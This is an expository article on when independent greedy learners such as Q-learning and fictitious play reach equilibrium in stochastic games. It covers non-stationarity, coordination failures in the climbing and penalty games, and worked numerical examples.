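# Independent Greedy Learners in Stochastic Games: When They Reach Equilibrium and When They Do Not

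## Stochastic games and what counts as successful learning

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn to act well by trial and error. Most of its theory concerns one agent in an environment whose rules never change. Stochastic games belong both to this field and to game theory, which studies several agents whose payoffs depend on each other's choices. A stochastic game, which computer scientists often call a Markov game, moves among states. In each state, the players' joint actions determine what each player earns now and how likely each state is to come next. Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. A typical example is a group of firms competing for a market over many years, where each year's decisions shape the next year's market.

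An independent learner in a stochastic game estimates how good each action is, mostly takes the one that looks best, and ignores that the other players are learning too. Whether several such learners reach an equilibrium depends on the kind of game, what they can observe, and how fast they revise their estimates. The definitions below start with a single agent.

### One agent

A Markov decision process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a stage payoff $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$, and a discount factor $0 \le \gamma < 1$. At each stage $t$, the agent sees the state, acts, receives a payoff $r_t$, and moves to the next state. The agent tries to maximize the expected value of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, so a payoff one stage away counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the same payoff now.

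Suppose there are two states and the discount factor is $\gamma = 3/4$. In state 1 the agent can keep, which gives a reward of 1 and leaves it in state 1, or send, which gives a reward of 0 and moves it to state 2. In state 2 it has no choice and receives a reward of 3 at every stage. State 2 is then worth $3/(1-3/4) = 12$, so sending is worth $0 + 3/4 \times 12 = 9$. Keeping once and then sending is worth $1 + 3/4 \times 9 = 7.75$, so the agent should send at once.

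The numbers 9 and 7.75 are values of the Q-function, which gives for each state and action the stage payoff plus the discounted value of what follows (the continuation payoff):

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

A stationary strategy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, that depends only on the current state. Every discounted decision process has an optimal stationary strategy, and an agent who knows the Q-function can find one by choosing the highest-valued action in each state.

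### Several players

In the next example, a second player controls state 2. The table gives this game, which Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman constructed in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*. As before, $\gamma = 3/4$.

| State | Who chooses | Action | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Player 1 | send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
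| 2 | Player 2 | keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this game only one player has a choice at a time. In a general stochastic game, all players act simultaneously in every state, with player $i$ choosing action $a^i$. The stage payoffs $r^i(s,a)$ and the transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ depend on the joint action $a = (a^1, a^2, \dots)$, and each player maximises its own discounted sum of payoffs. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss, identical-interest if all players receive the same payoff, and general-sum if no such restriction holds.

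A stationary equilibrium is a set of stationary strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone, whatever the starting state. Economists call it a Markov perfect equilibrium.

The two-state game has no stationary equilibrium in which both players act without randomising. If Player 1 always keeps or always sends, Player 2 does best to do the same. If Player 2 always keeps or always sends, Player 1 does best to do the opposite. One player therefore gains by switching, whichever pair of actions they choose.

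The game does have an equilibrium in random strategies. For Player 1 to randomise in state 1, keeping and sending must have the same value. Keeping for ever is worth $1/(1-3/4) = 4$, so sending must be worth 4 too, which makes state 2 worth $16/3$ to Player 1. In state 2, Player 1 gets $3 + 3/4 \times 16/3 = 7$ if Player 2 keeps and $0 + 3/4 \times 4 = 3$ if Player 2 sends. If Player 2 sends with probability $q$, the average $7 - 4q$ must equal $16/3$, so $q = 5/12$. The same reasoning for Player 2 shows that Player 1 sends with probability $2/3$. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that this is the game's only stationary equilibrium. It is odd that the players must randomise, since both can see everything and neither has anything to hide.

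### Existence, and a way to compute

Shapley proved that every two-player zero-sum stochastic game has a stationary equilibrium. In his model, each pair of actions has a positive chance of ending the game, and payoffs are not discounted. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) works through this model and shows that if the smallest stopping chance is $s$ and the largest payoff is $M$, no player can expect to win or lose more than $M/s$ in total. A constant stopping chance of $1/4$ is equivalent to a discount factor of $3/4$.

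His proof also yields a method of computation. In a one-shot zero-sum game, write $\text{val}$ for the payoff that Player 1 can guarantee itself by the best random choice of action. It equals the payoff to which Player 2 can hold Player 1 down. Suppose $v(s')$ is a guess at what each state is worth to Player 1. The guess turns every state into a one-shot game, the auxiliary stage game, whose payoffs are the stage payoffs plus the discounted guess for the next state. Shapley's operator $T$ replaces the guess for a state by the value of its auxiliary game:

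$$(Tv)(s) = \text{val}\Big[\, r^1(s,\cdot) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,\cdot)\, v(s') \Big].$$

This operator is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most the discount factor $\gamma$. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, the payoffs of their auxiliary games differ by at most $\gamma d$, because the transition probabilities sum to one and the discount factor multiplies the result. The values of these zero-sum games then also differ by at most $\gamma d$, because each player can keep its optimal strategy from one game in the other and lose no more than that. Applying the operator repeatedly therefore converges from any starting guess to a single fixed point, which holds the true value of each state. Optimal play in the auxiliary games at that point is a stationary equilibrium.

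For example, suppose we change the two-state game so that Player 2's payoffs are the negatives of Player 1's. Player 1 now keeps in state 1, Player 2 sends in state 2, and the states are worth 4 and 3 to Player 1. Starting from the guess $(0, 0)$, the operator produces $(1, 0)$, then $(1.75, 0.75)$, then about $(2.31, 1.31)$. The largest error goes from 4 to 3 to 2.25 to about 1.69, so each step multiplies it by exactly the discount factor.

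Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, proved that a stationary equilibrium exists for any number of players and any payoffs. The proof also contains a contraction, though a weaker one. When the strategies of all the other players are fixed, a player faces an ordinary decision process with a unique best value for each state. Each set of strategies therefore determines a set of best replies for every player. Fink showed that the mapping from strategies to best replies satisfies the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some set of strategies has everyone playing a best reply but does not show how to find it.

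### Why general-sum games have no such operator

Outside zero-sum games, nothing can replace $\text{val}$ in general. A one-shot general-sum game can have several equilibria that pay the players differently, so "the value of the game" has no single meaning, as Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021) point out in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*. Even with a rule that selects one equilibrium in each auxiliary game, the contraction would be lost. At the equilibrium of the original two-state game, Player 2 is exactly indifferent in state 2, while Player 1 gets 7 if Player 2 keeps and 3 if Player 2 sends. A tiny change in Player 2's estimates can therefore flip its choice and change Player 1's value for the state by 4. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because whenever one player is indifferent between two outcomes, so is the other.

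The effect appears when both players start from guesses of zero in the original game, and in each round choose their better action given the current guesses, then update. Both players keep in the first round. Player 1 switches to sending in the second, and Player 2 does the same in the third. Player 1 goes back to keeping in the fourth, and both keep again in the fifth. Over these rounds, Player 1's estimate of state 2 is 3, 5.25, 1.69, 2.95 and 5.21, while the equilibrium value is 5.33. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that from this starting point no equilibrium-selection rule of this type makes the values converge to those of the stationary equilibrium.

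Their other, more surprising negative result is that players in a general-sum game, unlike a single agent, can know the Q-functions of the equilibrium exactly and still be unable to recover the equilibrium from them. In the two-state game, raising Player 1's payoff for sending from 0 to 0.25 and its payoff when Player 2 keeps from 3 to 3.25 means Player 2 has to send with probability $1/2$ instead of $5/12$. Yet every entry of both players' Q-functions stays the same. The value of state 2 to Player 1 does change, because it depends on how often Player 2 sends, but the Q-functions do not contain that frequency.

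Zinkevich and colleagues generated random games with simultaneous moves. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the selection rules they tried converged to a stationary equilibrium. So iteration usually worked on games of that size, but was not guaranteed to work on any given one. The general computational problem also looks hard. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is complete for PPAD, the complexity class that also captures finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game. They took this as a sign that polynomial-time algorithms are unlikely. By this measure, though, adding states makes the problem no harder than the one-shot case.

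### Q-learning and its guarantee

Shapley's operator requires the payoffs and transition probabilities. Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan analysed in 1992, does without them. The agent keeps a table of estimates $\hat{Q}(s,a)$. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving $r$ and landing in state $s'$, it changes one entry:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \hat{Q}(s,a) + \beta\,\big( r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a') - \hat{Q}(s,a) \big).$$

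The step size $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. Each update uses the observed next state instead of averaging over all possible next states, so it is a noisy sample of the equation that defines $Q$.

For a single agent, $\hat{Q}$ converges with probability one to the true Q-function under three conditions. Ozdaglar and colleagues present Tsitsiklis's 1994 version of the theorem.

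- **A fixed environment.** The payoffs and transition probabilities depend on the state and on the agent's own action, and they do not change over time.
- **Endless trial.** The agent updates every state-action pair infinitely often.
- **Suitable step sizes.** For each pair, the step sizes sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. A step of $1/n$ at the $n$-th update qualifies.

The condition on trying actions is easy to violate. Suppose the single agent from the earlier example starts in state 1 with all estimates at zero and always acts greedily. If it happens to keep first, its estimate for keeping becomes positive while its estimate for sending stays at zero, so it always keeps. The estimate for keeping rises to 4, and the agent never learns that sending is worth 9. The usual remedy is an exploration rate, a small probability of taking a random action instead of the greedy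 one. In this example the agent would also have to restart occasionally, because it cannot leave state 2.

The step sizes must shrink, but not too fast. If they shrink as fast as $1/n^2$, their sum is finite and the estimate can stall before it reaches the true value. If they do not shrink at all, the estimate keeps fluctuating with every random transition. The proof resembles the argument for Shapley's operator. Suppose every estimate is within $D$ of the truth. Then the updates aim, on average, at targets within $\gamma D$ of the truth. The noise averages out because the squared steps have a finite sum, so all estimates eventually lie within some distance smaller than $D$, and the argument repeats from there. Convergence is slower than with a known model. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that exact iteration converges at a geometric rate, while sampled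 updates have only sublinear guarantees.

When a second player is also learning, the first player's environment is no longer fixed, because it includes the second player's changing behaviour.

### What players know

Results about learning in stochastic games depend heavily on what a player knows and observes, and Ozdaglar and colleagues distinguish three levels of information. In the model-based setting, a player knows its own payoff function and the transition probabilities, and it observes the others' actions. In the model-free setting, it knows neither, but it observes the state, its own payoff and the others' actions. In the payoff-only setting, it observes only the state and its own payoff, and it may not know that other players exist. A player does not know its opponent's payoffs in any of these settings, so it cannot tell that a game is zero-sum.

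A player's information also determines what sort of Q-function it can keep. A player who sees the others' actions can estimate $Q^i(s,a)$ for every joint action and separately form a belief about how the others will act. Fictitious play works this way, with each player replying greedily to the observed frequencies of the opponent's past actions. A payoff-only player can estimate only a value for each of its own actions, with the others' behaviour averaged in. The obvious approach for such a player is to run Q-learning as if it were alone.

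### Two standards

Learning should do better than computing an equilibrium strategy in advance and never departing from it, which is a trivial way for a player to settle down. In the original two-state game, Player 1 would send with probability $2/3$ forever. Against a Player 2 who always sends, that strategy earns about 0.89 from state 1, while keeping would earn 4.

Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, proposed two properties for learning rules. A rule is rational if a player using it comes to play a best reply whenever the other players settle on stationary strategies. It is convergent if play settles when all players use it. If everyone uses a rule with both properties, they reach an equilibrium, because play settles and each player is then best-replying to the others.

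None of the existing algorithms that Bowling and Veloso examined met both standards. Q-learning is rational if its exploration fades slowly enough, because opponents who have settled are part of a fixed environment and the single-agent theorem applies. It has no general guarantee of convergence against other learners. Minimax-Q, Littman's 1994 version of Q-learning for zero-sum games, replaces the maximum in the update with $\text{val}$. Its estimates converge to the equilibrium Q-functions if every joint action occurs infinitely often in every state, but a player who acts on them plays the cautious strategy even against a foolish opponent. In matching pennies, where one player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, that player keeps randomising evenly against someone who always shows heads, and earns 0 on average when it could earn 1. Bowling and Veloso's own rule varied its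 learning rate on the principle "learn quickly while losing, slowly while winning". They proved that it was rational, but had only experimental evidence that it converged.

"Settles down" also needs a careful definition when the learners are greedy. The two-state game has no equilibrium without randomisation, but a greedy player randomises only when it explores or breaks a tie, so its actions can never settle at sending with probability $2/3$. The long-run frequency of its actions can settle there, and so can the belief an opponent forms by watching them. Ozdaglar and colleagues therefore say that greedy learners converge when their beliefs about each other's strategies approach a stationary equilibrium and their estimated Q-functions approach that equilibrium's Q-functions.

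## What changes when the environment contains another learner

When two players both run Q-learning as if alone, each estimates the value of its actions averaged over the other's behaviour, which changes as the other learns. The rules of the game stay fixed, so a given pair of actions in a given state always has the same payoffs and the same probabilities for the next state.

### The averaged environment

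Let $\pi^2_t(a^2|s)$ be the probability that Player 2 chooses $a^2$ in state $s$ at stage $t$. Player 1 then faces these transition probabilities and payoffs:

$$p^1_t(s'|s,a^1) = \sum_{a^2} \pi^2_t(a^2|s)\, p(s'|s,a^1,a^2), \qquad r^1_t(s,a^1) = \sum_{a^2} \pi^2_t(a^2|s)\, r^1(s,a^1,a^2).$$

With more players, the product of all the others' strategies replaces $\pi^2_t$, as in the version of the formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The environment is non-stationary for Player 1 because its payoffs and transition probabilities change when the others change their strategies.

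Suppose Player 1's action "go" leads to a good state with probability 0.9 if Player 2 plays L and 0.1 if Player 2 plays R. If Player 2 plays L with probability $x$, the chance of reaching the good state is $0.1 + 0.8x$. When $x$ falls from 0.8 to 0.3, that chance falls from 0.74 to 0.34. A player who keeps choosing "go" earns less even though neither its own strategy nor the game has changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes this point formally for discounted payoffs in general.

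How much this matters depends on Player 1's alternatives. Suppose "wait" reaches the good state with probability 0.5 whatever Player 2 does. Then "go" is the best reply when $x$ is above 0.5 and "wait" is the best reply when it is below, so the change in Player 2's behaviour reverses Player 1's best reply.

Player 1 may take a long time to adjust. With a step size of $1/n$, its estimate is a plain average of everything it has observed. After 1,000 tries at a success probability of 0.74, it needs another 1,500 tries at 0.34 before the average drops to 0.5. A constant step size of 0.1 would get there in about nine tries, but the estimate would keep fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The shrinking steps that guarantee convergence for a single agent also make Player 1 slow to respond when the other player changes.

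### Where the convergence proof breaks

The proof for a single agent tracks the largest distance $D$ between the estimates and the true Q-function. With a second learner, each stage still has a true Q-function $Q_t$, the values Player 1 would face if Player 2 froze its strategy at that moment. Without sampling noise, updating every entry with step size $\beta$ still shrinks the distance to $Q_t$ by a factor of $1 - \beta(1-\gamma)$.

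The proof then applies the same inequality again from the new, smaller distance, and this is the step that fails. It requires the next update to aim at the same Q-function. If the true Q-function moves by as much as $d$ between updates, the bound becomes

$$D_{t+1} \le \big(1 - \beta(1-\gamma)\big) D_t + d,$$

which no longer forces the distance to zero. It only keeps it from settling above $d/(\beta(1-\gamma))$. With $\gamma = 3/4$, $\beta = 0.01$ and $d = 0.001$, that ceiling is 0.4. Cutting the step size to 0.001 while the drift stays the same raises the ceiling to 4.

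The argument would hold if the drift shrank faster than the step size, as it does when players learn on two timescales or hold their strategies fixed for long phases. Ordinary independent learners do neither. Their estimates change at similar speeds, and a greedy reply can turn a tiny change in an estimate into a large change in behaviour. If Player 2 has two actions, L and R, and an exploration rate of 0.1, it plays L with probability 0.95 while L looks better and 0.05 as soon as R does. That switch lowers Player 1's chance of reaching the good state from 0.86 to 0.14 in a single stage, however small the step size.

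Player 1 can still meet the theorem's other two conditions, endless exploration and suitable step sizes, since both depend on its own behavior. Learning may still succeed even though the proof no longer holds. If both players' strategies settle, the drift stops and the single-agent proof applies from then on, but the theorem does not establish whether they will settle.

### When the past matters

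Non-stationarity is only part of the problem. Suppose Player 2 played L on a fixed schedule, with probability 0.8 for the first thousand stages and 0.3 after that. The probabilities Player 1 faces would change over time, but the state, the action and the stage number would be enough to predict them. The process would still be Markov, meaning that given these, earlier events would add nothing to the prediction.

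When Player 2 is learning, its current strategy depends on its past experience. It probably plays L in a state if L has earned it high rewards on recent visits there, and R if L has earned it low ones. Player 1 can therefore take the same action in the same state at the same date and reach the good state with probability 0.86 after one history and 0.14 after another. The history depends partly on Player 1's own past actions, which affected Player 2's rewards.

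The Markov property fails for an independent learner only if different pasts leave the other learner behaving differently and the difference affects something the first learner observes. Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat (2011), in *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian*, gave formal conditions for this failure in terms of divergent learning paths and the observability of the effects of others' actions. The complete system remains Markov if its state includes both players' tables and update counts, but neither player can see the other's table.

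A stationary strategy may no longer be the best one against an opponent that learns, because taking a worse action now can lead to a higher return by changing what the opponent does later. An independent learner does not account for this, because its Q-function captures the effect of its actions on the future only through the next state.

The same drift can mislead researchers who analyse such systems. A permutation test compares a statistic with its value on shuffled data, which makes sense only if the order of the data does not matter. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that these tests gave inflated results on data from Q-learners whose exploration decreased over time, and that the problem remained when neural networks replaced the Q-tables.

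### Hunters who ignore each other

Tan's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1993) reports one of the first experiments on independent Q-learners. Hunters chased randomly moving prey on a grid. Each hunter could see prey only within a limited visual field, and received a reward for a capture and a small penalty for every other move. When one hunter could capture prey alone, independent learners did far better than hunters that moved at random. Hunters that shared policies or successful episodes learned faster, but ended up performing no better than independent learners.

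Results changed when a capture needed two hunters, both on or next to the prey. With two prey on the grid, each independent hunter learned to head straight for a prey. If both chose the same one, they caught it. If they chose different ones, they failed and were penalized. Their performance still fluctuated noticeably late in a run of 10,000 trials. When Tan let each hunter see its partner's position, the hunters started more slowly because the extra information greatly enlarged their tables, but they overtook the independent ones. Hunters who also shared what they saw did better still. The independent hunters came last even with a single prey, though heading straight for it might seem to be enough.

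Non-stationarity explains at most part of this gap. A hunter that cannot see its partner would be handicapped even if the partner had stopped learning, because the hunter's best move depends on whether the partner is near or far. Isolating the effect of learning requires games in which only the other player's action is hidden.

### Choosing between equally good equilibria

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, compared independent learners with joint-action learners in identical-interest games with one state. Joint-action learners see their partner's actions and keep a value for each pair of actions.

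In the simplest game, both players earn 10 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. If both choose at random, each action is worth 5 on average, so their estimates favour neither. If each player then breaks the tie independently, they could easily choose different actions. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, call this the Pareto-selection problem, in which several equilibria are equally good but the players earn less if each plays their part of a different one.

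Claus and Boutilier had the learners in this game choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{\hat{Q}(a)/T}$, a smoothed reply that is almost random when the temperature $T$ is high and almost greedy when it is low. As the temperature fell, one matching pair of actions became slightly more common by chance, both players' estimates for their actions in that pair rose, and both chose those actions more often. Over 100 trials the learners coordinated quickly, on each equilibrium about half the time. Joint-action learners did only slightly better. They have more information, but they average the joint values over the partner's past behaviour, which gives nearly the same value that an independent learner estimates directly.

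### Good joint actions that look bad

The climbing game is harder. Both players receive the payoff in the cell:

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b | Player 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Player 1 plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both to play a, and it is an equilibrium. Both playing b is also an equilibrium, but a worse one. Early on, while Player 2 still chooses almost at random, Player 1's actions are worth on average

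- a: $(11 - 30 + 0)/3 = -6.33$
- b: $(-30 + 7 + 6)/3 = -5.67$
- c: $(0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67$

Player 2's averages are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both players therefore move to c, which is the best reply to a partner who acts at random but is not part of the best pair of actions.

The players are not in equilibrium when both play c, because Player 1 would earn 6 instead of 5 by switching to b. If Player 2 plays c greedily and explores at rate $\varepsilon$, action b is worth $6(1-\varepsilon) - 5.67\varepsilon$ to Player 1, and c is worth $5(1-\varepsilon) + 1.67\varepsilon$. Player 1 therefore learns to prefer b only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.12. Once Player 1 plays b, Player 2 also gains by switching to b, but only if Player 1's exploration rate is below about 0.08. Both then play b and earn 7.

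Once both players choose b, they stay there. If Player 2 chooses only between a and b, Player 1 prefers a only when Player 2 plays it more than 47% of the time, which Player 2 will not do as its exploration fades. If both players had started with a, the best equilibrium, they would have kept playing it at any exploration rate below about 0.52, but it is very hard for them to reach from elsewhere. Claus and Boutilier observed this path in their simulations, where both learners settled on c before one moved to b and the other followed.

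Matignon and colleagues call such an equilibrium shadowed, meaning that at least one player can lose more by deviating from it alone than any player could by deviating alone from another joint action, in this case both playing c. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the same difficulty relative overgeneralization, in which learners settle for behaviour that is safe locally but poor for the group.

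The penalty game, also from Claus and Boutilier, has a variable penalty $k$. Each player earns 10 if both play a or both play c, 2 if both play b, $k$ if one plays a and the other c, and 0 otherwise. Against a random partner, a and c are each worth $(10 + k)/3$ and b is worth 0.67, so b looks best once $k$ is below −8. Consistent with this, fewer simulation runs reached a good equilibrium as the penalty grew.

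Average payoffs against a random partner describe only the start of learning, and the schedule for reducing exploration can change the outcome. Matignon and colleagues ran independent Q-learners in the penalty game with $k = -100$, where action b looks much better at first. Each of 1,000 trials lasted 3,000 rounds, and the exploration temperature started at 5,000 and fell by a constant factor every round. The learners never reached a good equilibrium with a factor of 0.9, but they reached one in 61.7% of trials with 0.99, 96.6% with 0.997, and 73.4% with 0.998. At 0.9 the temperature drops below 1 after about 80 rounds, while at 0.998 it is still around 12 when the trial ends. A player cannot tell from the game in advance which schedule to use. In the climbing game, even the best schedule they found succeeded in only 16% of trials.

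The same problem occurs in multi-state games. Matignon and colleagues also tested a game in which Player 1 chooses at the start between a safe route and a route to a state where both players must pick matching actions. With no penalty for a mismatch, independent Q-learners always ended up on the better second route. With a penalty of −100, they ended up there in 6% of 200 trials and took the safe route in the rest.

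### They do converge, to something

Ozdaglar and colleagues mention Tan's paper and Claus and Boutilier's in passing as negative results, in which learning fails to converge because of non-stationarity. This description fits Tan's fluctuating hunters better than it fits Claus and Boutilier's paper, which states a convergence theorem. In their one-state games with identical payoffs, the probability of playing some equilibrium approaches one for both independent and joint-action learners, provided that step sizes shrink suitably, every action keeps a positive probability, each player tries every action infinitely often, and exploration goes to zero.

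Their argument is a sketch. To leave an equilibrium, the players usually need to make many exploratory moves close together, which becomes rarer as exploration fades. Away from equilibrium, some player has a better reply and eventually finds it, because the partner mostly repeats the same action. This happens in the climbing game, where the players move from both playing c to both playing b.

The theorem does not say which equilibrium the players will reach, and Claus and Boutilier doubted its practical value for complicated games. As exploration fades, each move towards equilibrium takes longer than the last, because the player that must switch tries alternatives less often and its step size shrinks. The proof sketch also relies on identical payoffs, which ensure that a better reply by one player raises the other's payoff too. In the two-state game of the previous section, by contrast, better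 replies form a cycle.

### A partner's exploration and the game's own noise

When one player explores, its random moves are noise to the others. If each of $n$ players explores independently at rate $\varepsilon$, the probability that at least one of them explores in a given round is $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is 0.19 for two players and 0.65 for ten. A player that updates its estimates after a partner's random move may then change its own behaviour, and the partner will respond to that change. Matignon and colleagues call this alter-exploration.

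One answer is to ignore bad outcomes, assuming that a partner's exploration caused them. An optimistic learner, called distributed Q-learning, does this by never lowering its estimates. It is provably optimal in games with identical payoffs and no randomness, but it cannot distinguish a partner's mistake from bad luck. In a noisy version of the climbing game, both playing b yields 14 or 0 with equal probability, the same average of 7 as in the original game. The learner keeps 14 as its estimate for b and prefers it to a, which yields 11.

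Matignon and colleagues tuned several rules as well as they could and measured how often each found the best joint action over 500 trials:

| Rule | Penalty game, $k=-100$ | Climbing game | Climbing game, noisy b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 97% | 16% | not tested |
| "Learn fast when losing" | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Optimistic | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Mostly optimistic | 100% | 100% | 82% |
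| Optimistic by frequency | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second row is Bowling and Veloso's rule, designed mainly to stabilise play between competitors. The "mostly optimistic" rule uses a larger step size to raise a value estimate than to lower it. The last rule weights the best payoff seen from an action by how often that payoff recurs, and it works only in one-state games. When every payoff in the climbing game was random, the last rule found the best joint action in 58% of trials and the mostly optimistic rule in none.

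Adding players makes it harder to separate these sources of noise. In a multiplayer penalty game with deterministic payoffs, tuned independent Q-learners succeeded in every trial with up to five players. When some payoffs were random, they succeeded in 100% of trials with two players, 98% with three, 6% with four and 10% with five.

More recent work examines when cooperation breaks down. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that independent Q-learners go through distinct phases of coordination and collapse as conditions vary, and attributes this to non-stationarity. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) finds that a cooperative equilibrium becomes unstable once the noise in a partner's behaviour passes a threshold, even if the equilibrium is much better for both players. Caution lowers the threshold because it penalises the cooperative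 action for its variable payoffs. In the climbing game, for example, a player who ranks actions by their worst payoff will choose *c*, whose worst is 0, over *a*, whose worst is −30, even if its partner plays *a* 99% of the time. *The Price of Paranoia* proposes adjusting the size of each update to how unpredictable the partner has been, which provably widens the range of conditions under which cooperation survives in symmetric coordination games.

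### Whose action earned the payoff

Credit assignment is a separate difficulty, and it remains even when every player uses a fixed strategy. When a team receives one payoff, each member must work out how much its own action contributed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of three drones that jointly improve a communication service but cannot tell from the shared payoff which of them deserves the credit.

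A player needs more tries to tell a good action from a bad one as the team grows. Suppose 101 players each choose well or badly, and the team earns the number who chose well. A player's own choice changes the payoff by 1. If the other 100 choose at random, their contribution has a standard deviation of 5, so the player needs about 200 tries of each action before the difference of 1 is twice the standard error. With a single partner, two tries of each would be enough.

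Delay can also hide a player's contribution. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) tested independent Q-learners in a repeated game where the fair outcome is to take turns winning. With three players, the learners scored 0.146 on a measure of turn-taking, while players choosing at random scored 0.359. A common measure of reward fairness barely showed this failure, with scores of 0.909 for the learners and 0.969 for random play. The paper's explanations include delay, since a player who lets another win is rewarded only several episodes later, too late for these learners to connect the two even with a discount factor of 0.999. It also cites changing opponents and the lack of any way to signal, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

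### Ways of responding to a moving target

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts learning rules by how they handle other players' changing behaviour. From least to most sophisticated, a learner can ignore the changes, forget old evidence, prepare for particular types of opponent, learn a model of the opponent, or reason about an opponent that is also reasoning about it. Independent Q-learning with shrinking steps ignores the changes, treating them as random fluctuation. Using a constant step size instead is a simple way to forget old evidence.

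## Fictitious play in a single repeated game

Independent Q-learning has no model of the other player, but fictitious play adds a crude one. In fictitious play, a player replies to the observed frequencies of its opponent's past actions, in effect assuming that the opponent draws every action from one fixed distribution. This assumption is false whenever the opponent is learning too. George Brown proposed the rule around 1950 as a way to solve games, and Ozdaglar and colleagues trace the name to his idea that one player could run the whole process alone, as a thought experiment.

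In a game with one state, no continuation payoff depends on what the players do now, so the belief about the opponent is all there is to learn. (With several states, players must also learn what each state is worth, which the next section takes up.)

### The rule

Let $\hat\pi^2_n$ be Player 1's belief after $n$ rounds, a list of probabilities with one entry for each of Player 2's actions. Write $a^2_n$ for the list that has a 1 at the action Player 2 took in round $n$ and zeros elsewhere. The belief update is

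$$\hat\pi^2_n = \hat\pi^2_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n}\big(a^2_n - \hat\pi^2_{n-1}\big),$$

which is a running average. If Player 2 has played heads in one of four rounds and then plays tails, the belief in heads goes from 1/4 to $1/4 - 1/20 = 1/5$. In the next round Player 1 makes a greedy reply, an action that maximises

$$\sum_{a^2} \hat\pi^2_n(a^2)\, r^1(a^1,a^2).$$

Player 2 does the same with the roles reversed. Neither player needs to know the other's payoffs or what kind of game it is playing. The rule is rational in Bowling and Veloso's sense, because once an opponent settles on a strategy, the average of its actions approaches that strategy.

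If both players' beliefs converge, they converge to an equilibrium. Suppose Player 1's average play converges to a distribution that gives action $a$ positive probability. Player 1 must then choose $a$ infinitely often, so $a$ is a best reply to its belief infinitely often, and therefore also to the belief's limit. The same holds for Player 2, but this argument does not show whether the beliefs converge.

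In most papers, and in the examples below, both players update at once. Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that in Brown's original version the players updated in turn, and that this small difference allows a much simpler convergence proof in a large class of games.

### Ten rounds of matching pennies

Player 1 wins when the coins match. Suppose both players start with heads and choose heads whenever their counts are tied.

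| Round | Player 2's heads–tails so far | Player 1's heads–tails so far | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | heads | heads | 1 |
| 2 | 1–0 | 1–0 | heads | tails | 2 |
| 3 | 1–1 | 2–0 | heads (tie) | tails | 2 |
| 4 | 1–2 | 3–0 | tails | tails | 1 |
| 5 | 1–3 | 3–1 | tails | tails | 1 |
| 6 | 1–4 | 3–2 | tails | tails | 1 |
| 7 | 1–5 | 3–3 | tails | heads (tie) | 2 |
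| 8 | 2–5 | 3–4 | tails | heads | 2 |
| 9 | 3–5 | 3–5 | tails | heads | 2 |
| 10 | 4–5 | 3–6 | tails | heads | 2 |

The pairs of actions come in runs, and the $n$-th run lasts $n$ rounds, so the hundredth run ends at round 5,050. By then Player 1 has played heads 49% of the time and Player 2 exactly half the time. Both averages are close to the equilibrium, in which each player plays heads with probability 1/2.

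### Average play and actual play

The players' actions are far from even odds. From round 4,951 to round 5,050, Player 1 always plays tails and Player 2 always plays heads, so Player 1 loses a hundred rounds in a row. Player 1 keeps playing tails because Player 2 has still played more tails than heads overall. An opponent who kept the same counts could predict Player 1's next move and win every round.

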